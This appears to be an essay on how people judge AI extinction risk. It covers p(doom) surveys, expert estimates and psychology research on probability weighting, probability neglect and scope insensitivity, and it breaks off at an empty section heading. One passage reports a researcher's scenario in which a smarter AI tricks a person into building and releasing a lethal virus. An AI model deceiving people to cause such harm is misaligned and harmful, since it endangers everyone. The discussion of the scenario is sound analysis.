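# How people reason about AI risk to their own lives, and whether caring about it requires a response

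## What the question asks, and how large the risk is said to be

Some people who build artificial intelligence (AI) believe that it could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. Both are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The subject reached a wide audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that the leading firms were racing to build systems they cannot control, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Many people who hear such warnings, and some who issue them, carry on much as before. Psychologists can help explain why, but whether this is a mistake is also a philosophical question.

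Suppose two friends, both aged 40, agree that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone within ten years. One has quit a marketing job to work on preventing it and has stopped paying into a pension. The other is keeping the job and the pension and planning a second child. People who have worked at AI companies differ in much the same way. Evan Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is to make AI systems' goals match human values, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, which he finds absurdly high. He told interviewers that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly lowered the risk. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes the same interviews, including one with Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government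 oversight.

Is either friend making a mistake? The 5% they share does not settle it, because it leaves out most of what a decision needs.

### Two probabilities and three kinds of response

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that by "doom" some people mean existential catastrophe, others human extinction, and others permanent disempowerment. The difference matters to the two friends because people could live through disempowerment.

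Many statements of p(doom) also lack a date. Forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or impact are called AI timelines. A common threshold is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses a narrower threshold for his own forecast, AI that could take over the world if its goals were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, but his 80% range runs from three to a hundred years away. He thinks that nobody should hold a much narrower range while informed people disagree this much, and that planning around a single year is unwise.

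Decision theorists calculate expected value by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results. A 1% chance of winning £1,000 has an expected value of £10. With roughly 8.3 billion people alive, a 5% chance that all of them die amounts to an expected loss of about 415 million lives, not counting future generations.

Neither friend can save 415 million lives by changing jobs, because the 5% is the probability that the catastrophe happens. The effect of a new career depends on the chance of making a difference, which is the probability that one person's act changes whether the catastrophe happens. That chance is certain to be far smaller than 5%. If it were one in a billion, a figure chosen only for illustration, the act would save about eight lives in expectation and improve the person's own chance of survival by one in a billion. So a person's estimate of how likely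 the catastrophe is doesn't determine whether they think personal effort is worthwhile.

People who do respond can do so in three ways. They can try to protect themselves by storing food or living far from any city, which helps only if some people survive the catastrophe and preparation affects who they are. They can help to reduce the risk for everyone through research, donations or political pressure, and whether this is worthwhile depends mainly on their chance of making a difference. Or they can change how they live by saving less, travelling sooner or skipping a long training. Whether that makes sense depends on how probable the catastrophe is and when it would come, not on their influence over it. The friend who quit marketing responded in two of these ways, by changing careers and abandoning a pension, and either decision could be wise even if the other was foolish.

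### What researchers and forecasters estimate

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has produced the longest series of estimates. It polled AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the survey's lead in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The survey's most quoted question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. In 2023 the median answer among 1,321 respondents was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports.

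A mean so far above the median suggests that a minority gave very high answers. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers answered at least 10%, and 26% answered at least 25%. A quarter of them answered 1% or less. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, treats this spread as the main finding, arguing that an outsider can usually trust an expert consensus but that none exists here.

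The sample may also be skewed. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which it kept 1,580. Its team thinks staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the team drew its list. Researchers who worry about AI may also be more likely to answer a survey about it. Korzekwa and co-authors checked for this kind of bias in the 2023 round and found that most groups had responded at similar rates, which partly eases the concern.

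Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized how the 2023 survey framed the extinction question. A separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, cited by Portfolio, gives this criticism some indirect support. When asked an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern. But the two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes. In the December 2024 survey, 83% found the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

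Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts a more exact question about the probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the answers depend heavily on the pace of AI progress. If AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert gives 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. These are low compared with the AI Impacts results, given that the death of a tenth of humanity is a much lower threshold than extinction. Part of the gap may arise because AI Impacts also counts disempowerment, which need not kill anyone. Some panellists also expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before deaths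 reached that scale.

Estimates based on other definitions of catastrophe look alarming beside these but are hardly comparable. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a 2026 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. In that study, $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic harm.

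Individual estimates cover almost the whole scale. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, below 0.01%. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely extinction or a comparable loss of control is before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, answered 60–80%. Some respondents called the risk low, and others said too little is known to give any estimate.

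People who think the risk is low tend to point to physical obstacles. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, who says a lethal virus is hard to make because the temperature, sequence and order of assembly all have to be right, and one misplaced piece ruins the whole. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies that a much smarter system could trick a person into building and releasing one. That would avoid the need for robots, but making the virus would still be as hard as Xing says. Broad and Metz's *AI could possibly end humanity* quotes Oren Etzioni, founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who thinks such systems are "very far away" and worries far more about an escaped virus than an escaped AI.

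The psychologist Steven Pinker objects more generally that it makes little sense to extrapolate to a superintelligence, because any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that later models are more intelligent than earlier ones in the ordinary sense of the word, and that if this continues they will eventually surpass humans. His answer seems adequate on whether AI can become more intelligent than people, but it leaves open how quickly such a system could act on its intelligence if it still had to wait for experiments. Much of the disagreement about the size of the risk is about that speed.

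So people disagree about whether this is a "low-probability" risk. It is at LeCun's figure, but not at 10%. According to IDM, many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers extinction the most likely outcome. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a drug. An argument for ignoring tiny probabilities therefore applies to some of these people's estimates but not to others.

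### The same numbers as a yearly risk of death

To compare the friends' 5% with ordinary dangers, one can convert it into an annual hazard, the probability of dying within a year given survival until then. If the hazard *h* is the same every year, the chance of surviving ten years is (1 − *h*)¹⁰. The friends put that chance at 95%, so

*h* = 1 − 0.95^(1/10) ≈ 0.0051,

or about 0.51% a year. Risk analysts often count in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. The friends' figure comes to about 5,100 micromorts a year, or 14 a day.

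In recent official life tables for the United States, a 40-year-old's chance of dying within a year is roughly 0.2–0.3%, or 2,000 to 3,000 micromorts, and is higher for men than for women. If the friends mean what they say, they believe AI is about twice as dangerous to them as everything else combined.

Other estimates give quite different results:

| Stated probability | Annual hazard | Micromorts a year if everyone dies |
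|---|---|---|
| 5% over 10 years | 0.51% | 5,100 |
| 10% over 10 years | 1.05% | 10,500 |
| 10% over 75 years | 0.14% | 1,400 |
| 5% over 24 years (Forecasting Research Institute median for 2050, rapid progress) | 0.21% | 2,100 |
| 1% over 24 years (the same, slow progress) | 0.04% | 420 |

The AI Impacts question sets no deadline, so its median of 10% could belong in the second row or the third. Part of that 10% covers disempowerment without death and belongs in neither row. The last two rows are upper limits because the panel's question covers any catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. An average person's own risk could be as little as a tenth of what those rows show.

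Assuming the risk is the same every year is also a simplification, and probably a poor one. If the danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet, the risk is lower than average this year and higher in some later year. If a 5% risk were concentrated in the ninth and tenth years, the friends would have eight years of ordinary life first.

The larger difficulty is that the risk of extinction by AI can't be calculated the way the life-table figure is. Statisticians get that figure by dividing the number of deaths among people aged 40 by the number of people that age. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that, since humanity has never gone extinct, the base rate is zero and any estimate ought to start there. That seems right as a starting point, but it gives little guidance on how far from zero to move, because no species could observe any other base rate for its own extinction,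 and there has never been an AI more capable than people to learn from.

These estimates rest on judgement. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stress, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, that no validated model or method produced them. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence before taking the figure seriously. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) gives a figure that is up from 3.38% about a year earlier. Robins may have good reasons for his estimate, but the decimal places don't reflect any measurement. Even Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to found deep learning, called a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" while conceding that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as International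 Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is aimed at government policy, where officials owe the public an explanation for what they impose. The two friends do not owe anyone such an explanation, but they still have to decide about the pension. Even if they decline to name a probability, by carrying on exactly as before they are treating the risk as small enough to ignore. Ord makes a similar point about timelines, using the example of a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but acts as if it will not erupt because the experts also find that credible.

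## How people perceive and weigh small probabilities

One of the two friends has given up a career and a pension in response to a 5% chance of death within ten years, while the other has made no visible changes. Laboratory studies with far smaller stakes find a similar split. When people are offered protection against a small chance of a loss, many pay several times what it is worth on average, and many others pay nothing.

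### Giving a small chance extra weight

Prospect theory, the best-known account of how people actually choose between gambles, replaces the probabilities in an expected-value calculation with "decision weights", which can be larger or smaller than the stated probabilities. This probability weighting doesn't require a false belief, since someone can know that a chance is 1% and still choose as though it were higher.

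Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured these weights in 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford. The students chose between gambles and certain gains or losses, and the researchers used these choices to estimate the certain amount that each student considered equivalent to each gamble. The median student found a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as a certain loss of $14, although the expected loss is only $4. A 90% chance of losing $200 seemed as bad as a certain loss of $155, which is less than the expected loss of $180.

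For losses, they fitted the formula

*w*(*p*) = *p*^δ / [*p*^δ + (1 − *p*)^δ]^(1/δ)

where *p* is the stated probability, *w* is the weight it gets in the decision, and δ measures how far the two diverge. If δ were 1, the weight would equal the probability. The median estimate was 0.69. For a 1% chance the numerator is 0.01^0.69, or about 0.042, and the denominator is about 1.05, so the weight is about 4%. The same calculation gives the other rows:

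| Stated chance of a loss | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 77% |

Under this formula, the friends' 5% would get about as much weight as 11% should. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) had already suggested in *Prospect theory* that overweighting small chances helps make both insurance and gambling attractive.

Their explanation is that people judge a probability by its distance from two reference points, impossibility and certainty, and are less sensitive to changes further from either. Going from no chance to a 10% chance therefore matters more to them than going from 30% to 40%. So people will pay extra to eliminate a risk entirely, and most would care more about cutting a danger from 1% to zero than from 4% to 3%. Nothing an individual can do would cut the risk from AI to zero.

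Tversky and Kahneman claimed only that the formula fits well for probabilities between 5% and 95%. Extended to a one-in-a-million chance, it would multiply the probability by about 70, but their data include no probabilities that small, and they warned that very small probabilities "can be either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether". The students also lost no money, since each received a flat $25. Even in this group of 25, three usually preferred to risk a loss when its probability was 10% or less.

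### Treating a small chance as zero

An experiment with real money suggests that those three students may not be exceptions. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid stayed close to the expected loss until the probability fell to 1%. At 1%, the bids split into two clusters, with some people bidding zero and others bidding far more than the expected loss of four cents.

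The two clusters of bids appeared again when McClelland and colleagues raised the loss from $4 to $40 and kept the chance at 1%, which suggests that the first result wasn't just due to $4 being too small to bother about. The clusters also lasted through 50 rounds, so the researchers could not attribute them to inexperience. An average of such bids describes almost nobody. Likewise, the 4% weight in the table may be a fair summary of a group but a poor guide to any one person.

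The laboratory subjects who bid zero resemble the many flood plain residents who go without flood insurance. *Ignoring Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2001) notes that people often fail to insure against rare, large losses even when the terms are very favourable. This is odd if insurance exists to protect people from ruin, but laboratory subjects in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) also bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One of the paper's two explanations is that people refuse to protect themselves against a loss of any size if its probability is below some threshold.

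Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that such a threshold could come from the time and effort it takes to find out the true probability of a rare event. A person who guesses that the chance is tiny may reasonably decide not to look it up, and so never learns that the insurance is a bargain. This could explain why someone scrolls past a headline about AI, but not why the friend who has accepted the 5% figure carries on as before.

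*High Stakes Decision Making*, a review of research on rare and serious losses, describes how people also dismiss risks with less calculation. They assume that the event "will not happen to me", which amounts to setting its probability at zero. Companies can do this too. Before the 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal in India, firms in the industry thought such an accident too improbable to be worth their attention.

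Most people have no definite probability in mind for the risk from AI, not even a stated 1%. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes experiments in which participants faced a very small chance of losing a large sum of money. Some were given exact probabilities and others ambiguous ones. In both conditions, many people would pay nothing for protection, while many others offered surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were ambiguous, fewer people paid nothing, and those who did pay offered more. If that carries over to AI, the lack of an agreed estimate should make people take the risk more seriously. But many people conclude that a risk nobody can calculate deserves no response. They may doubt that the danger exists at all, whereas the participants knew that a loss was possible.

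### Reading about a risk and living with it

How people learn the odds may partly explain why they sometimes overweight small probabilities and sometimes dismiss them. In a 2004 study by Ralph Hertwig and three colleagues, *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, half of the participants read the odds of each gamble. The other half saw no odds, but could press two buttons as often as they liked to sample what each option paid before making one choice that counted.

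One problem offered a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Among people who had read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, as expected if people overweight a 10% chance. Among those who had sampled the outcomes instead, only 28% did. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

One reason for this gap is that participants drew few samples, typically about 15 in all, or about seven from each option. If a gamble has a 10% chance of loss, the probability of not seeing the loss in seven draws is 0.9⁷, or 48%. Many participants therefore never saw the loss and chose as if it did not exist. Critics have argued that people who sampled enough would behave like those who read the odds. Dirk Wulff and colleagues pooled later experiments in 2018 and found that small samples did account for much of the gap.

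People know about extinction by AI only from descriptions, which the evidence so far suggests should lead them to overweight it, at least while they are reading. But they also sample the risk as they live through it. Each year without a catastrophe is another draw without a loss, and nobody could draw the loss and learn from it. If the friends' 5% estimate is right, there is a 95% chance that ten years will pass uneventfully. Ten such years are therefore very weak evidence that the risk is small, and weaker still if the danger lies in systems that nobody has built yet, though they may seem like stronger evidence to someone who has lived through them.

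Concern plausibly jumps when people hear an estimate of the risk, then sinks as ordinary life resumes. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) describes a similar pattern in earthquake insurance, where the share of people with cover rises sharply after an earthquake and then falls steadily as memories fade. The parallel is imperfect because the insurance buyers had experienced an earthquake, and nobody has experienced human extinction.

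It is also hard to infer how much weight people give AI risk from how they live. Participants in insurance experiments could buy complete protection, but nobody sells complete protection against AI. A person who has changed nothing may be treating a 5% risk as zero, or may be weighting it as if it were 11% but see no protective step worth taking. We can't use the insurance experiments to determine which is true.

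### When the outcome drives out the odds

So far the outcomes have been sums of money, which few people dread. Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome is while giving little weight to how likely it is. The best-known demonstration comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Other people answered the same question about a $20 penalty. The median answers were:

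| Chance of the bad outcome | To avoid a $20 penalty | To avoid an electric shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

The cash answers are close to what the weighting formula implies. It gives a 1% chance a weight of 4%, or about 80 cents on $20, and a 99% chance a weight of about 95%, or $19. The shock answers are much further off. If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, the formula values avoiding a 1% chance of one at about 40 cents, but people offered $7. Rottenstreich and Hsee found something similar with pleasant outcomes. Most people preferred a certain $50 to a certain kiss from their favourite film star, but most preferred the kiss when each was only a 1% chance.

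Sunstein argues from findings like these that when a bad outcome provokes strong feeling, people attend to the outcome and hardly at all to its likelihood. Large differences in probability may still matter to them, but much less than standard theory predicts. He distinguishes this probability neglect from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A vivid film about a rogue AI might work through availability, by raising a viewer's estimate of the risk, or through neglect, by making the viewer give that estimate less weight without changing it.

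People can even give more weight to a vivid risk than to a broader risk that includes it. In one study in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (Johnson, Hershey and colleagues, 1993), people offered more for flight insurance that covered death from terrorism than for flight insurance that covered death from any cause. Similarly, a person might find "an AI causes human extinction by designing a virus and tricking someone into releasing it" more alarming than "AI causes human extinction", although the second includes the first and must be at least as probable.

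Probability can also affect people's choices more than their feelings. Sunstein cites a study in which people set maximum prices for risky investments. The prices varied with the probability of a loss, but the worry people reported barely did. In other studies, people waiting for an electric shock were more aroused when they expected a stronger one, but the probability of the shock made no difference. Someone could therefore be badly frightened by a 1% or a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe and still make sensible decisions about a pension. How frightened a person feels is also poor evidence of how probable they think the catastrophe is.

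### Does neglect survive closer testing?

Sunstein's own experiment gives his argument less support than the electric shocks do. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. He assigned them at random to a risk of one in a million or one in 100,000, and to a plain description of the cancer or a gruesome one. They answered by ticking one of seven amounts from $0 to "$800 or more". The mean answers, with medians in brackets, were:

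| Cancer risk | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 ($25) | $133 ($100) |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194 ($100) | $241 ($100) |

Under standard theory, people should be willing to pay at least ten times as much to remove a tenfold larger risk. The mean answer rose by 173% with the plain description and by 81% with the gruesome one. That fits Sunstein's prediction, but he reports that the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. In dollars the increases were nearly equal, at $123 and $108, so much of the contrast arises because the gruesome description started from a higher figure. The answer sheet also limited responses, since a student who would pay $100 to remove the smaller risk could not tick $1,000 for the larger one. The experiment does establish that even well-educated people given exact figures respond far too weakly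 to a tenfold difference in risk, with or without the gruesome details.

Emotion may not be the main reason people are insensitive to probability. In *Valuing Money and Things* (2010), Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov argued that money is the special case. Anyone can multiply $20 by 1%, but there is no obvious way to multiply a shock, a holiday or a death by 1%, so people judge the outcome and the chance separately and combine them loosely. If this is right, calm people will be nearly as insensitive as frightened ones to whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 10%.

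Another weakness of the shock experiment is that each person saw only one probability. Someone asked about a 1% chance of a shock may not know how to judge that number with nothing to compare it with. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) addressed this in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* by showing each person two probabilities at once. Forty students in Basel first said how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects. They then chose between pairs of drugs, and between pairs of money gambles in which the amounts they had named replaced the side effects.

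Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. One drug has a 15% chance of causing fever, an expected loss of 3 francs, and another has a 10% chance of causing insomnia, an expected loss of 2.50 francs. A student who weighs the odds would choose the drug that might cause insomnia, while one who considers only the worst outcome would choose the drug that might cause fever, whatever the probabilities. When the choices were about money, the researchers classed 60% of the students as following expected value and 5% as considering only the worst outcome. When the same students chose between drugs, the figures were 30% and 45%. On average, students reversed 46% of their choices between the two versions.

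In a further study, 96 students had to click on boxes on a screen to see the probabilities and outcomes. When the outcomes were amounts of money, they looked up both equally often. When the outcomes were side effects, they opened fewer boxes overall and looked up outcomes slightly more often than probabilities, about 4.5 times against 4.0 per choice, so they were not literally ignoring the probabilities. Pachur and colleagues compared a model that ignores probabilities with a version of prospect theory whose probability weighting could be more strongly curved for emotional outcomes. The two explained the choices between drugs about equally well, so "neglect" may be an extreme form of probability weighting.

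People can still give too little weight to differences in probability when they see the probabilities side by side. Sunstein cites a safety survey in which more than 40% of respondents would pay the same to reduce a risk of death despite a large change in its probability. In another, people who considered both options would pay only 20% more to cut the risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, when three times as much would be proportionate. These questions were hypothetical, however, and Sunstein expects people to do better when neglecting the odds harms them in ways they notice. He mentions a study in which frequent flyers, who would spend the most time in the queues, were less willing than others to accept delays for tighter airport security.

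Hearing conflicting estimates of a risk may lead people to overestimate it. The economist Kip Viscusi gave people one high and one low estimate of a danger, attributing one to government and the other to industry. His subjects treated the high estimate as more informative, whichever source it came from. So someone who hears one computer scientist put the chance of AI catastrophe at 99.9% and another put it below 0.01% may end up closer to the first estimate than the evidence warrants.

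### Making small risks easier to judge

Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman studied what people need to tell small probabilities apart. Sunstein reports that, without help, their participants offered about the same average insurance premium against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. The same was true of one in 650, one in 6,300 and one in 68,000. Each participant saw only one figure, which looked merely small on its own. The researchers also asked people to judge the safety of chemical plants, and a single comparison, such as the chance of dying in a car accident, was not enough. People began to distinguish the plants only when they read fairly detailed accounts of other situations with different levels of risk.

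The micromort figures for AI can be part of such a scale. In recent years, road accidents in the United States have killed a little over 100 people per million a year. The friends' 5,100 micromorts a year are more than 40 times as many, a comparison that may concern someone who shrugs at "5%". But putting a judgement beside a count of deaths can make the judgement look better supported than it is. It would be more honest to include two or three rival estimates of AI risk on the scale, although Viscusi's result suggests that readers would focus on the highest.

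Feelings also limit how much comparisons help people judge risks. Sunstein describes experiments by Peter Sandman and colleagues on nuclear waste, which outrages people, and radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into homes but mostly doesn't outrage them. At identical levels of risk, people felt far more threatened by the waste. Outrage affected their perception about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Showing people how the danger compared with normal levels reduced this to the equivalent of a 2,000-fold difference. Discussing a small risk also tends to make people more concerned about it, even if most of what they hear is that the risk is tiny.

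Pictures seem to help people weigh small probabilities better than numbers alone do. In 2001 Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham asked people what they would pay for a safer car, and showed some of them the risk as a few marked dots in a field of thousands. The amounts those people gave were much closer to proportional to the reduction in risk than the amounts from people who saw only numbers.

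Another remedy is to describe the risk over a longer period. *High Stakes Decision Making* lists an excessive focus on short time horizons among the reasons people fail to see that a decision has high stakes. When people were told that the chance of being killed on a single car journey is 0.00000025, or one in four million, 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. In 1978, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein instead described the risk over a driving lifetime of about 40,000 journeys, which comes to about 1%, and 39% of people said they would wear one. Carmen Keller, Michael Siegrist and Heinz Gutscher found a similar effect with floods in 2006. People who read about the risk over 30 years perceived more danger than people who read about it for a single year. A flood with a 1% chance each year has a 26% chance of happening at least once in 30 years. Both studies recorded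 only what people said, so they don't show whether anyone went on to wear a belt or buy insurance.

The seat-belt answers also help to decide between the two accounts of small chances. If the weighting formula held for very small chances, people would give a chance more weight relative to its size the smaller it was. The formula would multiply the friends' 5% over a decade by about two, but the equivalent 0.51% a year by about five, so people would worry more about a risk stated year by year. The drivers did the reverse, as they would if they treated chances below some threshold as zero.

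The same estimate of AI risk can therefore seem grave or negligible depending on the period used to express it. The friends' 5% over ten years averages about 14 in a million per day. The daily figure is the easiest to dismiss and the least accurate, since the danger is unlikely to be the same every day.

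## Why more deaths do not bring proportionally more concern

Expected value depends on the size of a loss as well as its probability, and people don't respond proportionally to either. Scope insensitivity is the tendency to value preventing a harm nearly the same regardless of its size. If this tendency extends to human extinction, someone could fully accept that AI might kill 8.3 billion people and be only slightly more concerned than if it might kill a few thousand.

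### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The best-known evidence came out of a dispute over the 1989 oil spill from the tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska. Exxon expected officials to claim damages for harm to wildlife that most Americans would never see. Nobody buys or sells such wildlife, so economists estimate its value by surveying people about what they would pay to protect it, a method called contingent valuation. Exxon hired a team to test the method.

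Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked shoppers at two malls how much they would pay for wire nets to keep migrating waterfowl from landing and dying in uncovered ponds of waste oil. Each shopper read only one figure for the number of birds that died this way each year, either 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000.

| Birds saved each year | Respondents | Mean offer | Median offer |
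|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Individual offers varied so widely that the study could have missed an increase of about 40% in the mean offer, but it would very likely have detected a doubling. Desvousges later recalled that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

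Exxon stood to gain from this result, since it made damage claims based on such surveys harder to defend. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, wrote in 2010 that Exxon had put no pressure on them, although Desvousges recalled that the team had proposed the study in response to a list of research ideas from the company. The team discarded 29% of the answers, mostly because people gave no figure or refused to pay as a protest. Treating the extreme offers differently did not change the result.

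The economist Michael Hanemann raised a more serious objection in 1994. The questionnaires also gave the deaths as a share of all the waterfowl, and even 200,000 deaths were only about 2%. Someone who cares whether the species survives, rather than about each bird, would have little reason to pay more for the larger number. That explanation is harder to defend when the victims are people.

### Images, good deeds and large numbers

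In *An Analysis of Dollar Responses to Public Issues*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) propose that the question about the ponds makes people picture one exhausted bird coated in oil, and that the amount they offer expresses how they feel about that picture, which is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. They call this "extension neglect" and also find it in judgments unrelated to charity. For example, people looking back on a painful medical procedure tend to judge it by a typical moment and give little weight to how long it lasted.

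Other surveys have produced similar results. Residents of four western American states would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 of their wilderness areas than to protect one. British respondents would pay 29% more for a programme that prevented three times as many road injuries. In a laboratory study, a tenfold difference in the number of lives saved had no effect on the amount people offered.

A rival explanation, which Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch suggested in 1992, is that respondents to such surveys are paying for moral satisfaction, the good feeling of having helped. A $25 donation may provide as much of it for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. This could well explain some of the offers, but not the patients' judgements of pain, because the patients weren't giving anything.

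A third explanation, from the psychologist Paul Slovic, is that people grow numb as the number of deaths rises. The first death is shocking, but each further one adds less to the shock. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in deaths doubled people's concern. The death of everyone would then concern them about 15 times as much as the death of a million people, although 8,300 times as many would die. But on the same assumption, the shoppers who read about 200,000 birds should have offered four times as much as those who read about 2,000. They offered only 10% more, which fits the single-image explanation better.

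The size of a loss affects people's concern when they see several sizes together, but not in the way expected value requires. Kahneman and Ritov described various species whose numbers had fallen by different amounts, and asked people how much of a $40 contribution they would spend on restoring each one. A steeper fall raised the contribution by about the same amount for a well-loved species as for an obscure one. This means people added the size of the loss to the appeal of the animal, because multiplying the two would have produced a larger increase for the well-loved species. People who hear that AI might kill everyone seldom have a smaller catastrophe to compare it with, and size affects concern least when there is no such comparison.

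### Do better surveys remove the problem?

Economists who use contingent valuation have disputed these conclusions for three decades. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, Richard Carson accepts that surveys can produce insensitive answers but denies that they generally do. He and his colleagues ran two large surveys with face-to-face interviews and extensive visual aids, and in both, people offered clearly more money for the larger benefit. In one, people offered more to restore two species of bird and two of fish in the waters off Los Angeles than to restore the fish alone. But the birds were the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon, and Kahneman and colleagues reply that people may care more about eagles than about white croaker, one of the fish. Their reply seems right, because the survey changed which animals were at stake as well as how many.

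Boyle defends the respondents on different grounds. Each of them saw only one number, like the people in the electric-shock experiment, whereas shoppers compare products side by side. That makes the bird study a hard test, but people reading news reports about AI risk face much the same difficulty.

A survey can pass a scope test and still show a weak response. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, point out that the usual test checks only whether people pay significantly more for more, not whether they pay enough more. They found just three studies with the data to judge that. In Carson's own work with Robert Mitchell on chlorinated drinking water, for example, a 600-fold increase in the risk of death raised the average offer only about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) continued the argument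 with a critical comment, *On the adequacy of scope test results*, and Whitehead (2024), in *They doth protest too much, methinks*, conceded one mistake but defended the rest of his criticism. Both sides could be right, since people answering a well-designed survey can notice size without responding in proportion to it.

The evidence for a related finding, the identifiable-victim effect, has weakened. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, reported that people give more to a single identified victim than to victims described by statistics. People who were taught about this discrepancy gave less to the identified victim and no more to the others. But Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the work and found no support for the effect. According to the FLoRA Replication Atlas entry on *Sympathy and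 callousness*, they estimated an effect of zero, with a 95% interval that reached at most 0.3% of the variation in the outcome. This is a problem for any theory on which a vivid image of one sufferer produces the concern, but it doesn't affect the bird study, because that compared small numbers with large ones and identified no victims.

### Is extinction worse than losing almost everyone?

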